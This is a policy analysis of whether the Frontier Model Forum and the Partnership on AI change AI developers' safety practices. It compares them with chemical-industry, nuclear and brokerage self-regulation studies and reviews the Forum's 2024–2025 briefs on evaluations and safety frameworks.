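# The Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI as channels for shared safety practice

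## The two organisations and three accounts of what they do

The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum are non-profit organisations through which companies that develop artificial intelligence try to agree on how to develop it safely. The Partnership, founded in 2016, includes civil society groups, universities and media organisations as well as companies. The Forum, founded in 2023, admits only companies that build or deploy the most capable AI models, and focuses mainly on severe dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Both hold meetings and publish guidance, which companies are not legally required to follow.

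The people who run the two organisations believe that this work makes AI safer. Outsiders have trouble checking this, because a company that runs a recommended safety test may have been running it before anyone recommended it, and a company that advertises its membership may have changed nothing since joining. Companies may also be following real guidance that mostly suits the companies that wrote it.

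### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google (with its London research company DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. The press release in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016) listed its tasks as advancing public understanding of AI and formulating best practices. According to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*, the plan grew out of about a year of conversations among research scientists at the five companies, and the founders said they would not use the Partnership for lobbying, at least for the moment. The first representatives were also scientists. *Partnership on AI* (Conn, 2016) named Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as co-chairs and Yann LeCun as Facebook's representative.

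Fortune (2016) reported that people from academia and non-profits would fill the rest of the partnership's board. The same report quoted Amazon's representative, Ralf Herbrich, who expected the partnership to "improve customer trust and benefit society". Press statements often sound like this, and a single one is weak evidence, but customer trust was among the stated aims from the first day.

The Partnership's membership widened quickly. When the research institute Data & Society (2017) announced in May 2017 that it was joining, it listed the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the AI researchers' association AAAI and OpenAI as existing partners, and Apple had by then joined the founders. It also listed seven themes for the work, including "safety-critical AI", fairness, labour and the economy, and AI for social good. The Partnership has therefore always had a wider agenda than safety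 in the Forum's sense, and its membership has grown to match. *PAI welcomes new global partners*, an undated Partnership on AI announcement, put the total at 114 organisations in 18 countries. By July 2026 the Partnership on AI claimed more than 150. Many of these organisations use AI, study it or campaign about it but do not build it. Mastercard, for example, joined in 2025, according to the Partnership on AI.

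Partners attend meetings, sit on steering committees and help to write guidance. They are also expected to apply that guidance in their own organisations, according to the Partnership on AI's *Our Partners* page. The Partnership's homepage features three frameworks, one on synthetic media (images, sound and video that AI generates), one on sharing the economic gains from AI, and one on releasing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run.

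The Partnership's foundation-model guidance is closest to the Forum's work. The Partnership on AI (2023) released it for public comment on 24 October 2023, after a year of meetings and workshops. It consulted people from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from research centres such as the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. For synthetic media, the Partnership also asked supporters to write up what they had done. Eighteen organisations sent in case studies, and the *PAI annual report 2025* (Partnership on AI, 2026) draws lessons from them.

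In July 2026 the Partnership announced a Progress Hub, where organisations will record the actions they take on responsible AI. The public will get access in spring 2027. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, explained in the announcement that the field "does not lack principles" but lacks proof of what good practice looks like. This is a frank statement from the head of a ten-year-old best-practice body, and it means the Partnership itself regards the evidence on effects as thin.

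### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023) reported that the four pledged to draw on their own expertise to reduce the risks of cutting-edge AI and to support industry standards. Google and Microsoft had also founded the Partnership seven years earlier, and OpenAI had been one of its first partners. The Forum was smaller than the Partnership and included only frontier developers.

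The Frontier Model Forum sets out three mandates in *Our mission*: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help information move among governments, academia, civil society and industry. Member fees fund this work, and representatives of the members oversee it. For the second mandate, the Forum helped set up the AI Safety Fund, which gives research grants. For the third, its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. That agreement stems from a founding mandate, recalled in the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, to "establish trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information among companies and governments.

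Most of the Frontier Model Forum's publicly visible work falls under the first mandate. Its *Publications* page lists eighteen issue briefs published between October 2023 and July 2026, along with five longer technical reports, a research update and five comments on government consultations. An issue brief is a short document, not binding on members, that sets out definitions or practices on one topic. The first brief, on red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults), appeared on 24 October 2023, the same day the Partnership released its guidance on foundation models and about a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit.

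Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024. The Forum said both had to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of putting safeguards into development.

The Frontier Model Forum's members are best taken to be Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, though the last firm confirmation is from June 2026. A 2025 copy of the Forum's *Membership* page lists all six, but a copy of its homepage from the second half of 2026 shows only the four founders, leaving out Amazon and Meta. There is better evidence that those two had not left. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026 that the Forum works with "our six member firms", and he named all six (*The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole 2026). The Forum's dated list of announcements records Amazon and Meta joining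 and nobody leaving. The homepage also promotes a technical report from April 2025, when Amazon and Meta were certainly members, so its list was either already out of date or only ever meant to show the founders.

### The vocabulary, and how a brief gets made

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Forum uses a looser test for membership. It counts a model as frontier if the model outperforms, on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of dangerous capability, every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore trail the leaders and still qualify. The Forum says it chose this threshold to let in more companies that could contribute.

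A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities or whether its safeguards hold. The Frontier Model Forum calls tests of dangerous capability "frontier capability assessments". One example is CyBench, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Meserole told Congress that Anthropic's model Mythos was the first to complete every task. Such scores are not enough to judge how much harm a model adds, so evaluators also want to know its uplift, which is how much it improves a person's ability to do the harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A model that explains a dangerous procedure very well may give little uplift if a search engine can find an explanation that is nearly as good.

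Companies publish frontier AI frameworks that set out in advance how they will respond to such results, including which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. A capability threshold is the level at which a framework starts to require more. When a company releases a model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Meserole took the CyBench result from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026. System cards are dated, so anyone judging the two bodies can compare what a company reported before and after a recommendation came out.

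The Frontier Model Forum organises its work into workstreams, each a continuing programme on one subject. In August 2024 it described five: biology, cyber, security, safety evaluations and safety frameworks. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists four, with evaluations no longer separate. By June 2026 the Forum had added one on nuclear risk.

The Forum starts a workstream by gathering specialists. For the cyber stream it convened a standing group of the people who lead evaluation and threat modelling (working out who might do harm, and by what steps) at its member companies. For biology it set up a similar internal group, then held workshops with outside biosecurity researchers from universities, industry and government. The Forum also interviews experts. It looks for points on which the participants agree or nearly agree, and writes these up as an issue brief. In the biology stream,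 bi-monthly meetings on threat models, evaluations, thresholds and safeguards fed into three briefs, published in December 2024, March 2025 and May 2025. On some subjects a longer technical report follows. For example, the Forum published four briefs connected with frameworks and evaluations, then a series of reports on how companies can put frameworks into practice.

Sometimes the work produces little more than agreed terminology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) starts by objecting that people use those three terms interchangeably, although they refer to different tools with different purposes. The Forum warns that confusing them leads to a reporting system too broad for anyone to act on.

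As the Forum describes this process, members do not commit to following the brief's recommendations, and nobody later checks whether they did. The Partnership's case studies provide a limited check of this kind for synthetic media, but each organisation wrote about itself.

### Three accounts and what each predicts

The two bodies describe their value in much the same way. Developers face similar problems, and some have solved parts of them. But rivals have few reasons to share their solutions, and some reason to worry about the law if they do. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control rules. A neutral body gives companies a place to meet and handles the paperwork. Specialists compare methods, the body writes down the best ones, and companies that were behind catch up. This report calls this explanation the practice account.

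A sceptic would say instead that the two bodies mainly give companies reputational cover, meaning credit for safety that a company gains from membership without changing its conduct. Membership signals to customers, journalists and legislators that a company takes safety seriously, and careless members benefit from the good reputation of careful ones.

On the remaining account, the companies that contribute the most money and staff choose the topics, and they tend to choose practices they already follow and dangers that also threaten their business. At least one case fits. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the three companies use the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation, in which a competitor violates their terms of service by training a cheaper model on their models' outputs.

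These accounts lead to different expectations about things that an outsider can, at least sometimes, observe.

| What to look at | The bodies spread practice | They give reputational cover | They serve the largest members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and detail of the texts | Guidance comes before most members act, in terms precise enough to show who complies | Guidance comes when public pressure peaks, in terms that every member already meets | Guidance comes when rules or revenue are at stake, and is precise where the largest firms already comply |
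| Cost to members | Some members pay in later releases, new staff or awkward disclosures | Fees and staff time only | Light for the largest, heavy for smaller rivals |
| Uptake by non-members | Outsiders adopt the tests and definitions because they are useful | Outsiders copy the pledges or want the badge | Outsiders comply because a law or a customer forces them, or are shut out of the benefits |
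| A member falls short | Other members press it to explain, and it mends its ways or leaves | Nothing happens and it keeps its membership | The reaction depends on how large the member is |

None of these signs is conclusive. Both bodies published on the same day in October 2023, just before a summit that would draw worldwide press coverage, as they might have if they wanted reputational cover. But the Partnership had been consulting experts on its guidance since April of that year, and a publication date shows when an organisation wanted attention, not when or why it did the work. Detail in a text is harder to fake. Nobody can breach a brief that lists elements a good framework might contain, but one that named a test, a score and a deadline would expose any member that fell behind. Companies are unlikely to accept that risk only for the sake of appearances.

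The public rarely sees what companies give up for safety. If a rival's specialists persuade a company's own specialists that its tests are too weak, and the company delays a model for a month, the public sees the release but never learns that an earlier date was planned. The public record therefore understates the evidence for the practice account. It is also biased the other way, because a company can describe any delay as a safety measure.

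Uptake by non-members means something different for each body. The Forum has only six members, which leaves many developers outside it for comparison. The Partnership has more than 150 partners, many of which will never train a large model, so it is better to compare partners that endorsed a given framework with partners that did not. Both comparisons are subject to a selection effect, a difference between the two groups that existed before the members joined or that determined who joined. The Forum creates one deliberately by requiring a record of safety work for admission. If its members turn out to be more careful than other developers, that may be only because the Forum admits careful developers.

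If an organisation that works by persuasion says nothing publicly when a member falls short, outsiders cannot tell whether it has raised the matter in private or not at all. This problem is acute for the Forum's information-sharing agreement. *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a review of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, describes the categories of information that the agreement covers but calls the details of its implementation and use "unclear". Sharing jailbreaks and security flaws unavoidably involves some secrecy, but as a result nobody outside the six companies can check the agreement's benefits.

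More than one of these accounts can be true. They may fit different companies. In the same meeting, one developer may learn a better test, another may find that it already does everything discussed, and a third may attend so that it can be listed as a member. They may also fit different topics, since a company may lose nothing by adopting common definitions for biological tests but a great deal by publishing the results. More than one can also fit a single act, such as sharing information about adversarial distillation. US officials estimate that distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in profit, according to one unnamed person who spoke to reporters. Meserole made a safety argument to Congress, that a copied model keeps the original's capabilities but loses its safeguards, so anyone can misuse it once it is released openly. Members can believe both, and information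 that helps with one problem helps with the other.

Reputation may even be what motivates the practice. A company bears the whole cost of running a stricter test, while everybody shares the benefit of a safer industry. Public credit gives the company some private return. This works as long as the credit goes to companies that run the test. It fails when membership alone earns the same credit, because companies can then get it by joining and doing nothing more. So evidence that members care about their image counts against the practice account only if they can also earn that credit without running the test.

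### Transmission and codification

The practice account contains two claims, one about transmission and one about codification. Transmission occurs when a company adopts a practice because of the Forum or the Partnership and would otherwise have adopted it later or not at all. Codification is writing down what some companies already do, whether or not others then adopt it. People often confuse the two because both end in a published text and in members that act in line with it.

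To see the difference, suppose that three invented companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, belong to an industry body. Since January, Alder has tested each new model by asking it to work out why a laboratory experiment with a dangerous virus failed, and experts grade the answers. In March, Birch decides to introduce the same test in September. Cedar has no plans to use it. In June, the body publishes a brief that recommends the test. Birch starts in August, a month early, because the brief saved its staff some design work. Cedar starts in October. By December, all three companies report the test in their system cards.

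Someone who reads only December's system cards sees full compliance. Someone who also reads the cards from before June sees an increase from one company to three and may credit the body with two adoptions. Neither has measured the body's effect, which is how much earlier each company adopted the test than it would have without the body. For Alder the effect is zero, because the brief only codified its existing practice. For Birch it is one month. For Cedar it depends on when the company would otherwise have adopted the test, which nobody observed. If Cedar would have waited another year, the body brought the test forward by twelve months, and Cedar accounts for nearly all of the total effect. But if a regulator had announced in May that it would soon ask for such tests, or if Cedar's staff had read about the test in Alder's system card, Cedar might have started in October anyway. The total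 effect on the three companies would then be Birch's one month.

Dates alone don't show whether a practice was transmitted, either. Birch may have planned a weaker test, with fewer questions and no expert graders, and switched to the better version after reading the brief. That would also be transmission, but a table of who runs the test wouldn't show it.

Codification can be useful even if the six companies that wrote a text learn nothing from it. If Alder and Birch both mean the same thing by the test, outsiders can compare their results. A company that enters the market later, or a regulator, could also learn a good deal from the text. But saying that a body codified practices is a smaller claim than saying that it changed its members' conduct. The two bodies and their supporters make both claims, sometimes about the same document. Among the people who endorsed the Partnership's guidance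 in 2023, Esha Bhandari of the ACLU praised an "effort to codify best practices", while Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI hoped that it could speed those practices up. The Forum said in 2024 that its series on evaluations aimed "to document emerging best practices", which is codification. In its 2025 annual report, however, the Forum claims that it "played a key role in pioneering" frontier AI frameworks.

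The timing of the frameworks makes that second claim hard to support. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a meeting of governments and companies, every member of the Forum signed commitments that required it to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Forum published its brief on the components of a framework in November 2024 and its brief on thresholds on 7 February 2025. A member that published on time was keeping a promise it had made in front of governments, and would have had to publish something even if the Forum had not existed. The Forum could, however, have influenced what the companies put in their frameworks, including which risks they covered and where they set the thresholds, and whether companies that had disagreed about these things in early 2024 agreed a year later.

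## What studies of self-regulation in other industries found

Economists and management scholars have studied for more than twenty years whether an industry's own safety programme changes what its members do. Most of the data come from American chemical companies. US law requires these companies to report what each plant releases, whether or not they take part in the industry's programme, so researchers can compare members with non-members. Nuclear power and stockbroking have stronger self-regulatory institutions, but their effects are harder to measure.

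### Responsible Care and its first test

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Industry polls also showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), a trade body of about 180 companies, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme every member had to adopt.

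In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme to find out how much an association can achieve by persuasion alone. The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which functions companies should carry out, but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, and a company could meet it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. A board member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which ran the programme, called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

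King and Lenox measured conduct with the Toxic Release Inventory, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected reports of each plant's toxic emissions since 1987. They followed 246 chemicals and weighted each by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the least toxic. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of those companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

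Raw totals would have been misleading, because big plants emit more than small ones and a maker of synthetic fibres emits more than a maker of industrial gases. King and Lenox therefore estimated what a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry and a given year, would normally emit, and scored each plant on the gap:

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from size, branch and year

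They standardised the gaps, averaged them across each company's plants, and compared how much members' and non-members' scores improved each year. After controlling for size, visibility, specialisation in chemicals and starting level of pollution, they found that members improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year. This difference is small, since a company's score typically moved by about 0.4 points from year to year.

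The companies that joined may have differed from the others in ways that these controls missed. King and Lenox therefore also compared each company only with itself over time, which removed the effect of any permanent trait. The gap was then no longer statistically significant. But this comparison relies only on companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, and there were few of them. King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that Responsible Care slowed its members down, but more confident that it had not sped them up.

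King and Lenox's comparison of the years before and after the launch gets less attention, but it is clearer evidence against the programme. Before 1990, CMA members and other companies were cutting their total toxicity-weighted emissions at about the same pace. From 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. The difference remained significant when they compared each company with itself over time.

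There are innocent explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more fully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were, or they may have made the cheap improvements earlier. King and Lenox also suggested that the programme might have helped non-members more than members, by turning the attention of campaigners and regulators towards companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's contribution to the industry's overall progress, a cut of nearly half in toxicity-weighted emissions over the period. Lenox himself credited that progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the same article an industry representative replied that the Johannesburg World Summit on Sustainable Development had recognised Responsible Care as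 a leading initiative, which is evidence of the programme's good reputation, a point King and Lenox had not disputed.

### Who joins, and why it matters

King and Lenox also looked at which companies were members in 1990. Large companies and those with well-known names were more likely to belong, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad image. Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and branch of the industry were also more likely to belong, as were companies in the dirtier branches.

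A voluntary programme might attract poor performers if outsiders cannot tell how careful each company is and give every member credit for the average. Suppose three companies deserve scores of 9, 6 and 3. As members they all get 6, so the weakest gains three points by joining and the strongest loses three. If the strongest can prove its record in some other way, it leaves, the average falls to 4.5, and the middle company has a reason to leave as well. In the end only the weakest company wants to be a member. Economists call this adverse selection. An association can prevent it by inspecting its members and expelling poor performers that do not improve.

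A related problem, moral hazard, arises after companies have joined. A member that gets credit for belonging however it behaves has less reason to spend money on safety. King and Lenox described membership as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a company could point to Responsible Care as proof that it had followed accepted practice. They also called it a "smoke screen", since a common code makes careful and careless companies look alike.

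The figures for Responsible Care support the idea of moral hazard better than the story of three companies. The CMA imposed the programme on its existing members, most of which had joined for lobbying and other services before the programme existed. Their high pollution in 1990 is therefore weak evidence of why companies join safety programmes. The companies that joined later are better evidence. They too polluted more than companies that stayed out, though the difference was smaller. But King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving. A company as large as Du Pont suffers so much from the industry's bad reputation that it may gain from staying in and working to improve that reputation, even while others do nothing.

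Selection affects whole industries too. In a chapter on trade associations' environmental codes, Jennifer Nash found that these codes had emerged only in industries that citizens and government thought untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. Comparing industries with and without codes would therefore make codes look worse than they are.

### Better corrections, and a different result for accidents

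Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger argued in the working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that King and Lenox had not settled the matter. King and Lenox's correction depended on the few companies that changed their membership, so it was bound to be imprecise. King and Lenox had also estimated the size of plants in earlier years from reported changes in production, which companies entered inconsistently. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

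To separate the effect of membership in Responsible Care from the reasons companies join, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for factors that affect whether a company joins but do not directly affect how much a particular plant pollutes. In their example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, which makes joining cheaper for Dow. If Dow joins, all its plants count as members' plants, including one in Louisiana that the New Jersey pressure did nothing to clean up. The method fails if the pressure does affect the Louisiana plant by another route, for example because Dow copies the New Jersey equipment there. Statistical tests can detect some of these failures but cannot rule them all out.

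The working paper covered 2,735 plants of 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001. In a simple comparison, members' plants released much more toxic pollution per employee. Most of that difference disappeared after the correction, which suggests that it came from the kind of company that joined. The remaining estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, ranging from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. The version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants over the same years, had a worse result for the programme. Members' plants had 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants of non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so this would amount to roughly four years of lost progress.

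Because the estimate changed so much between two versions of the study, it is weak evidence that Responsible Care made pollution worse. But every version rules out a large reduction in pollution, as do King and Lenox's results.

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants of 1,867 companies from 1988 to 2001, using the regulatory pressure that companies faced over pollution to correct for selection. They estimated that participation prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. When they matched members' plants with similar plants of non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates are reductions, but neither is obviously right, because matching can only account for differences that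 researchers have recorded.

One possible reason the programme prevented accidents but did not reduce pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while routine emissions mostly harm people outside the plant. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's result fits King and Lenox's theoretical argument that an association can spread good practice without penalties when the practice also benefits the company that adopts it. If this explanation is right, companies needed only information to run their plants more safely, but would have needed some form of compulsion to cut their emissions.

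### What compulsory certification changed

King and Lenox thought that checks by independent outsiders, who could tell clean companies from dirty ones, might finally make Responsible Care effective. The association did introduce such checks. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a preliminary draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), describes how. In 1996 members could volunteer for peer review. In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. The scheme started in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their audits.

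The association had a practical reason to change the programme. By 2002 laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the activities in the original programme, up from 13 per cent in 1988. Following the codes by then mostly meant doing what the law already required, and some companies had begun to distance themselves from a programme that no longer set them apart.

A rule that starts on a known date gives researchers a cleaner test than a decision to join. They can compare how members' plants changed after 2005 with how non-members' plants changed over the same years, which cancels out any constant difference between the two groups and any trend that affects both. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made this comparison for 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically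 discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same kind of comparison for 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were.

This was a disappointing result for people who blamed the programme's failure on the lack of inspection. But the auditors certified only that a company had procedures for setting goals, assessing progress and correcting faults, known as a management system. They did not check whether it emitted less. A less gloomy possibility for the accident result is that members had already learned how to prevent accidents in the 1990s, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's estimates suggest, so auditors may have had little to add.

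In other programs, audits of management systems have sometimes coincided with better results. Responsible Care modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. According to the review of earlier research in the 2013 draft, the two most systematic studies of that standard found that certified plants cut their pollution more than others, while another study found no correlation between certification and emissions reductions. ISO 14001 certification is voluntary, but the chemical association required every member to obtain its certificate. This may explain some of the difference in results between ISO 14001 and Responsible Care, since a plant that volunteers for an audit probably intends to do well in it.

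### Nuclear operators and stockbrokers

The usual counter-example to Responsible Care comes from nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear plant operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees's book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), is named for its main idea, that another serious accident at any plant would turn the public and the government against all the operators.

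The institute inspects and rates each plant, using teams that include experienced people from other operators who can recognize a badly run control room. It shares the ratings with the chief executives of the operating companies but not with the public, so a chief executive whose plant does badly has to face peers who know it. Insurers also take the ratings into account, so a poor one costs the company money. Confidentiality makes staff more likely to be candid with inspectors, but it also means outsiders cannot check the institute's results for themselves.

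Operators faced pressure from a federal regulator as well as from their peers. King and Lenox noted that the institute had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. The agency then carried out its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Operators knew it might inspect them if they ignored their peers. They also had less reason than most companies to keep secrets from each other, because government regulation limited the competition between them.

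Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. His judgement rests on a close study of one industry, and it could not be tested by comparing members with non-members, because the operators joined at the same time. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when an industry has few companies, almost all of them typically adopt a programme at once, which makes its effects hard to isolate. The federal agency also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which would have made plants safer with or without the institute. So the evidence that the nuclear programme worked is weaker than the evidence that the chemical programme did little to reduce pollution.

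Stockbroking goes further by making the industry's own body part of the legal system. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation funded by brokerage firms, and it has become a model for people who want a new AI standards body. It writes rules for brokers, examines their books, and can fine them, suspend them or bar them from the industry. A trade association could not do most of this on its own authority, but FINRA can because federal law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one open to general brokers. An expelled firm therefore loses its business, whereas a chemical company that left the CMA could have gone on making chemicals.

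The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's securities regulator, supervises FINRA. FINRA must file its rules with the SEC, and most changes need the SEC's approval. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can also inspect FINRA and discipline it if it fails to enforce the rules. This supervision helps with a problem King and Lenox identified in the chemical industry, where antitrust law limited the penalties competitors could impose on each other. An agreement among competitors to punish one of them looks much less like a cartel when a public agency reviews the rules and the penalties.

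FINRA is an example of a self-regulatory body that gets its power from compulsory membership. That leaves no ordinary group of brokers outside it to compare with its members, so its effect on conduct is as hard to measure as the nuclear institute's.

### When such bodies work, and what carries over to AI

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King argued that effective programmes get their coercive power from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. He said they also evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and give members a forum for changing the rules. He believed that his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise, but the studies of certification do not support this for emissions or accidents.

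The studies also suggest that an impartial check does little good unless it examines the right thing, and that members must not be able to avoid the penalty by resigning. Chemical auditors confirmed that companies had management systems, but emissions followed the same course as before. Nuclear inspectors watched people running reactors, which is closer to what causes accidents. Where neither condition holds, the accident study suggests that a body can still spread practices that save members at least as much money as they cost.

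Some of these findings are encouraging for the Forum. It has six members, far fewer than the CMA, and economists have long argued that small groups cooperate more easily because each member bears a large share of the loss if the effort fails. Each of the six could plausibly suffer from another's disaster, as the nuclear operators could. The Forum's entry requirement gives it some protection against adverse selection but none against moral hazard, because the Forum has no sanctions for a member whose standards slip after joining. The Partnership's wide membership exposes it more to adverse selection, since a careless developer can appear on the same list as universities and civil liberties groups.

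In other respects the comparison is less favourable. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, so they lose more by sharing what they know than the nuclear operators did. The United States has no agency that licenses AI models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, so the Forum could not refer a member that refuses to improve to a regulator with the power to shut its system down. Judging by the chemical industry, both bodies should find it easier to spread measures that protect the developer itself, such as defences against model theft, than measures that mainly benefit other people, such as delaying a profitable model to test it for longer.

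The biggest obstacle to judging self-regulation in AI may be the lack of an agreed measure of harm. Chemical companies wrote their own emissions reports, as AI companies do their system cards, but the emissions reports were useful because the law made every sizeable plant, whoever owned it, report the same chemicals in pounds every year. System cards have no common unit, and each developer decides largely for itself which tests to report. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is probably harder still to study, since the industries they were writing about produce things that can be weighed.

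An outsider can observe whether an AI company has adopted a practice, such as running a particular test before releasing a model. This is useful to know, but the chemical auditors certified the same sort of fact, and it told people little about emissions. The Forum also has too few companies for a statistical study. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 companies and still could not estimate the effect of membership precisely. With six members and a few dozen possible comparisons, no statistical method will detect an effect of ordinary size, so researchers have to trace one practice at a time, as in the example of Alder, Birch and Cedar.

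## The Forum's documents on safety evaluations and frontier AI frameworks

The Forum's briefs and reports are the easiest part of its work to examine because they are public and dated. Between July 2024 and August 2025, it published eight general documents on how to test frontier models and how to write and apply a frontier AI framework. Amazon and Meta had already joined, so these documents show how much six competitors were willing to recommend together, and how precisely.

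### The briefs of 2024 and early 2025

The Frontier Model Forum published *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* on 31 July 2024, after interviews and workshops with safety experts from its member companies. The document contains six recommendations. Evaluators should consult specialists in the danger they are testing for. They should test the finished product with its safeguards as well as the bare model, and test it against deliberate attack as well as ordinary use. They should vary the wording of their prompts, because small changes can alter the score a great deal, and consider measuring marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people can already do. Finally, they should take a "nuanced approach" to publishing their tests. Publication lets outside experts check the results, but the questions can leak into the training data of later models and make the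 test unreliable, so the Forum suggested publishing some questions and withholding the rest.

In a progress update a month later, the Frontier Model Forum listed decisions that evaluators often face: how much testing is enough, whether to measure marginal or absolute risk, and how much of their methods and data to disclose. A definite answer to any of these would require some company to spend time or money, so they are useful questions for assessing the later documents.

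In November 2024, the Frontier Model Forum published *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which it called a "preliminary consensus among member firms". It drew on the commitments companies had made at the Seoul summit, the frameworks some members had already published, and expert advice. Under the document, a framework should identify risks, set thresholds, describe the safeguards and how the company will assess its models against the thresholds, and explain who inside the company is responsible. Footnotes match most of these components to particular Seoul commitments.

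The brief's firmest recommendation is that a company should commit to pausing development or public release if the risk remains too high after safeguards. The Forum noted that every existing framework already included such a commitment and that the Seoul commitments required it. Other parts of the brief leave the details to the company. For example, a company might reassess risk at every "2x, 4x, or 6x increase in capabilities". Over a 36-fold increase, a company that chose 6x would reassess twice, while one that chose 2x would reassess five times. There is also no agreed unit for measuring such increases.

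The research organisation METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a comparison of these frameworks in August 2024, before the Forum described what they had in common. A later edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), notes that every policy in the original study used capability thresholds. The Forum's November brief directs readers to METR's work for examples.

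The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* followed in December 2024, based on published research and advice from members' experts. Its main distinction is between testing a model before and after the developer adds safeguards. In a maximal capability evaluation, testers look for the most dangerous thing the model can do without safeguards, and may train it further or give it extra tools. In a safeguard evaluation, they try to get past the safeguards. Without this distinction, two companies could both report that a model gave no help with a pathogen, even though one model lacked the knowledge and the other had it but refused to share it.

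The December brief also covers trials that measure uplift. For maximal capability evaluations, the Forum advised testers to imagine a specific attacker, such as someone who has stolen a model but lacks the computing power to retrain it much, rather than one with unlimited resources. This is realistic, but assuming a weaker attacker also makes a model look safer.

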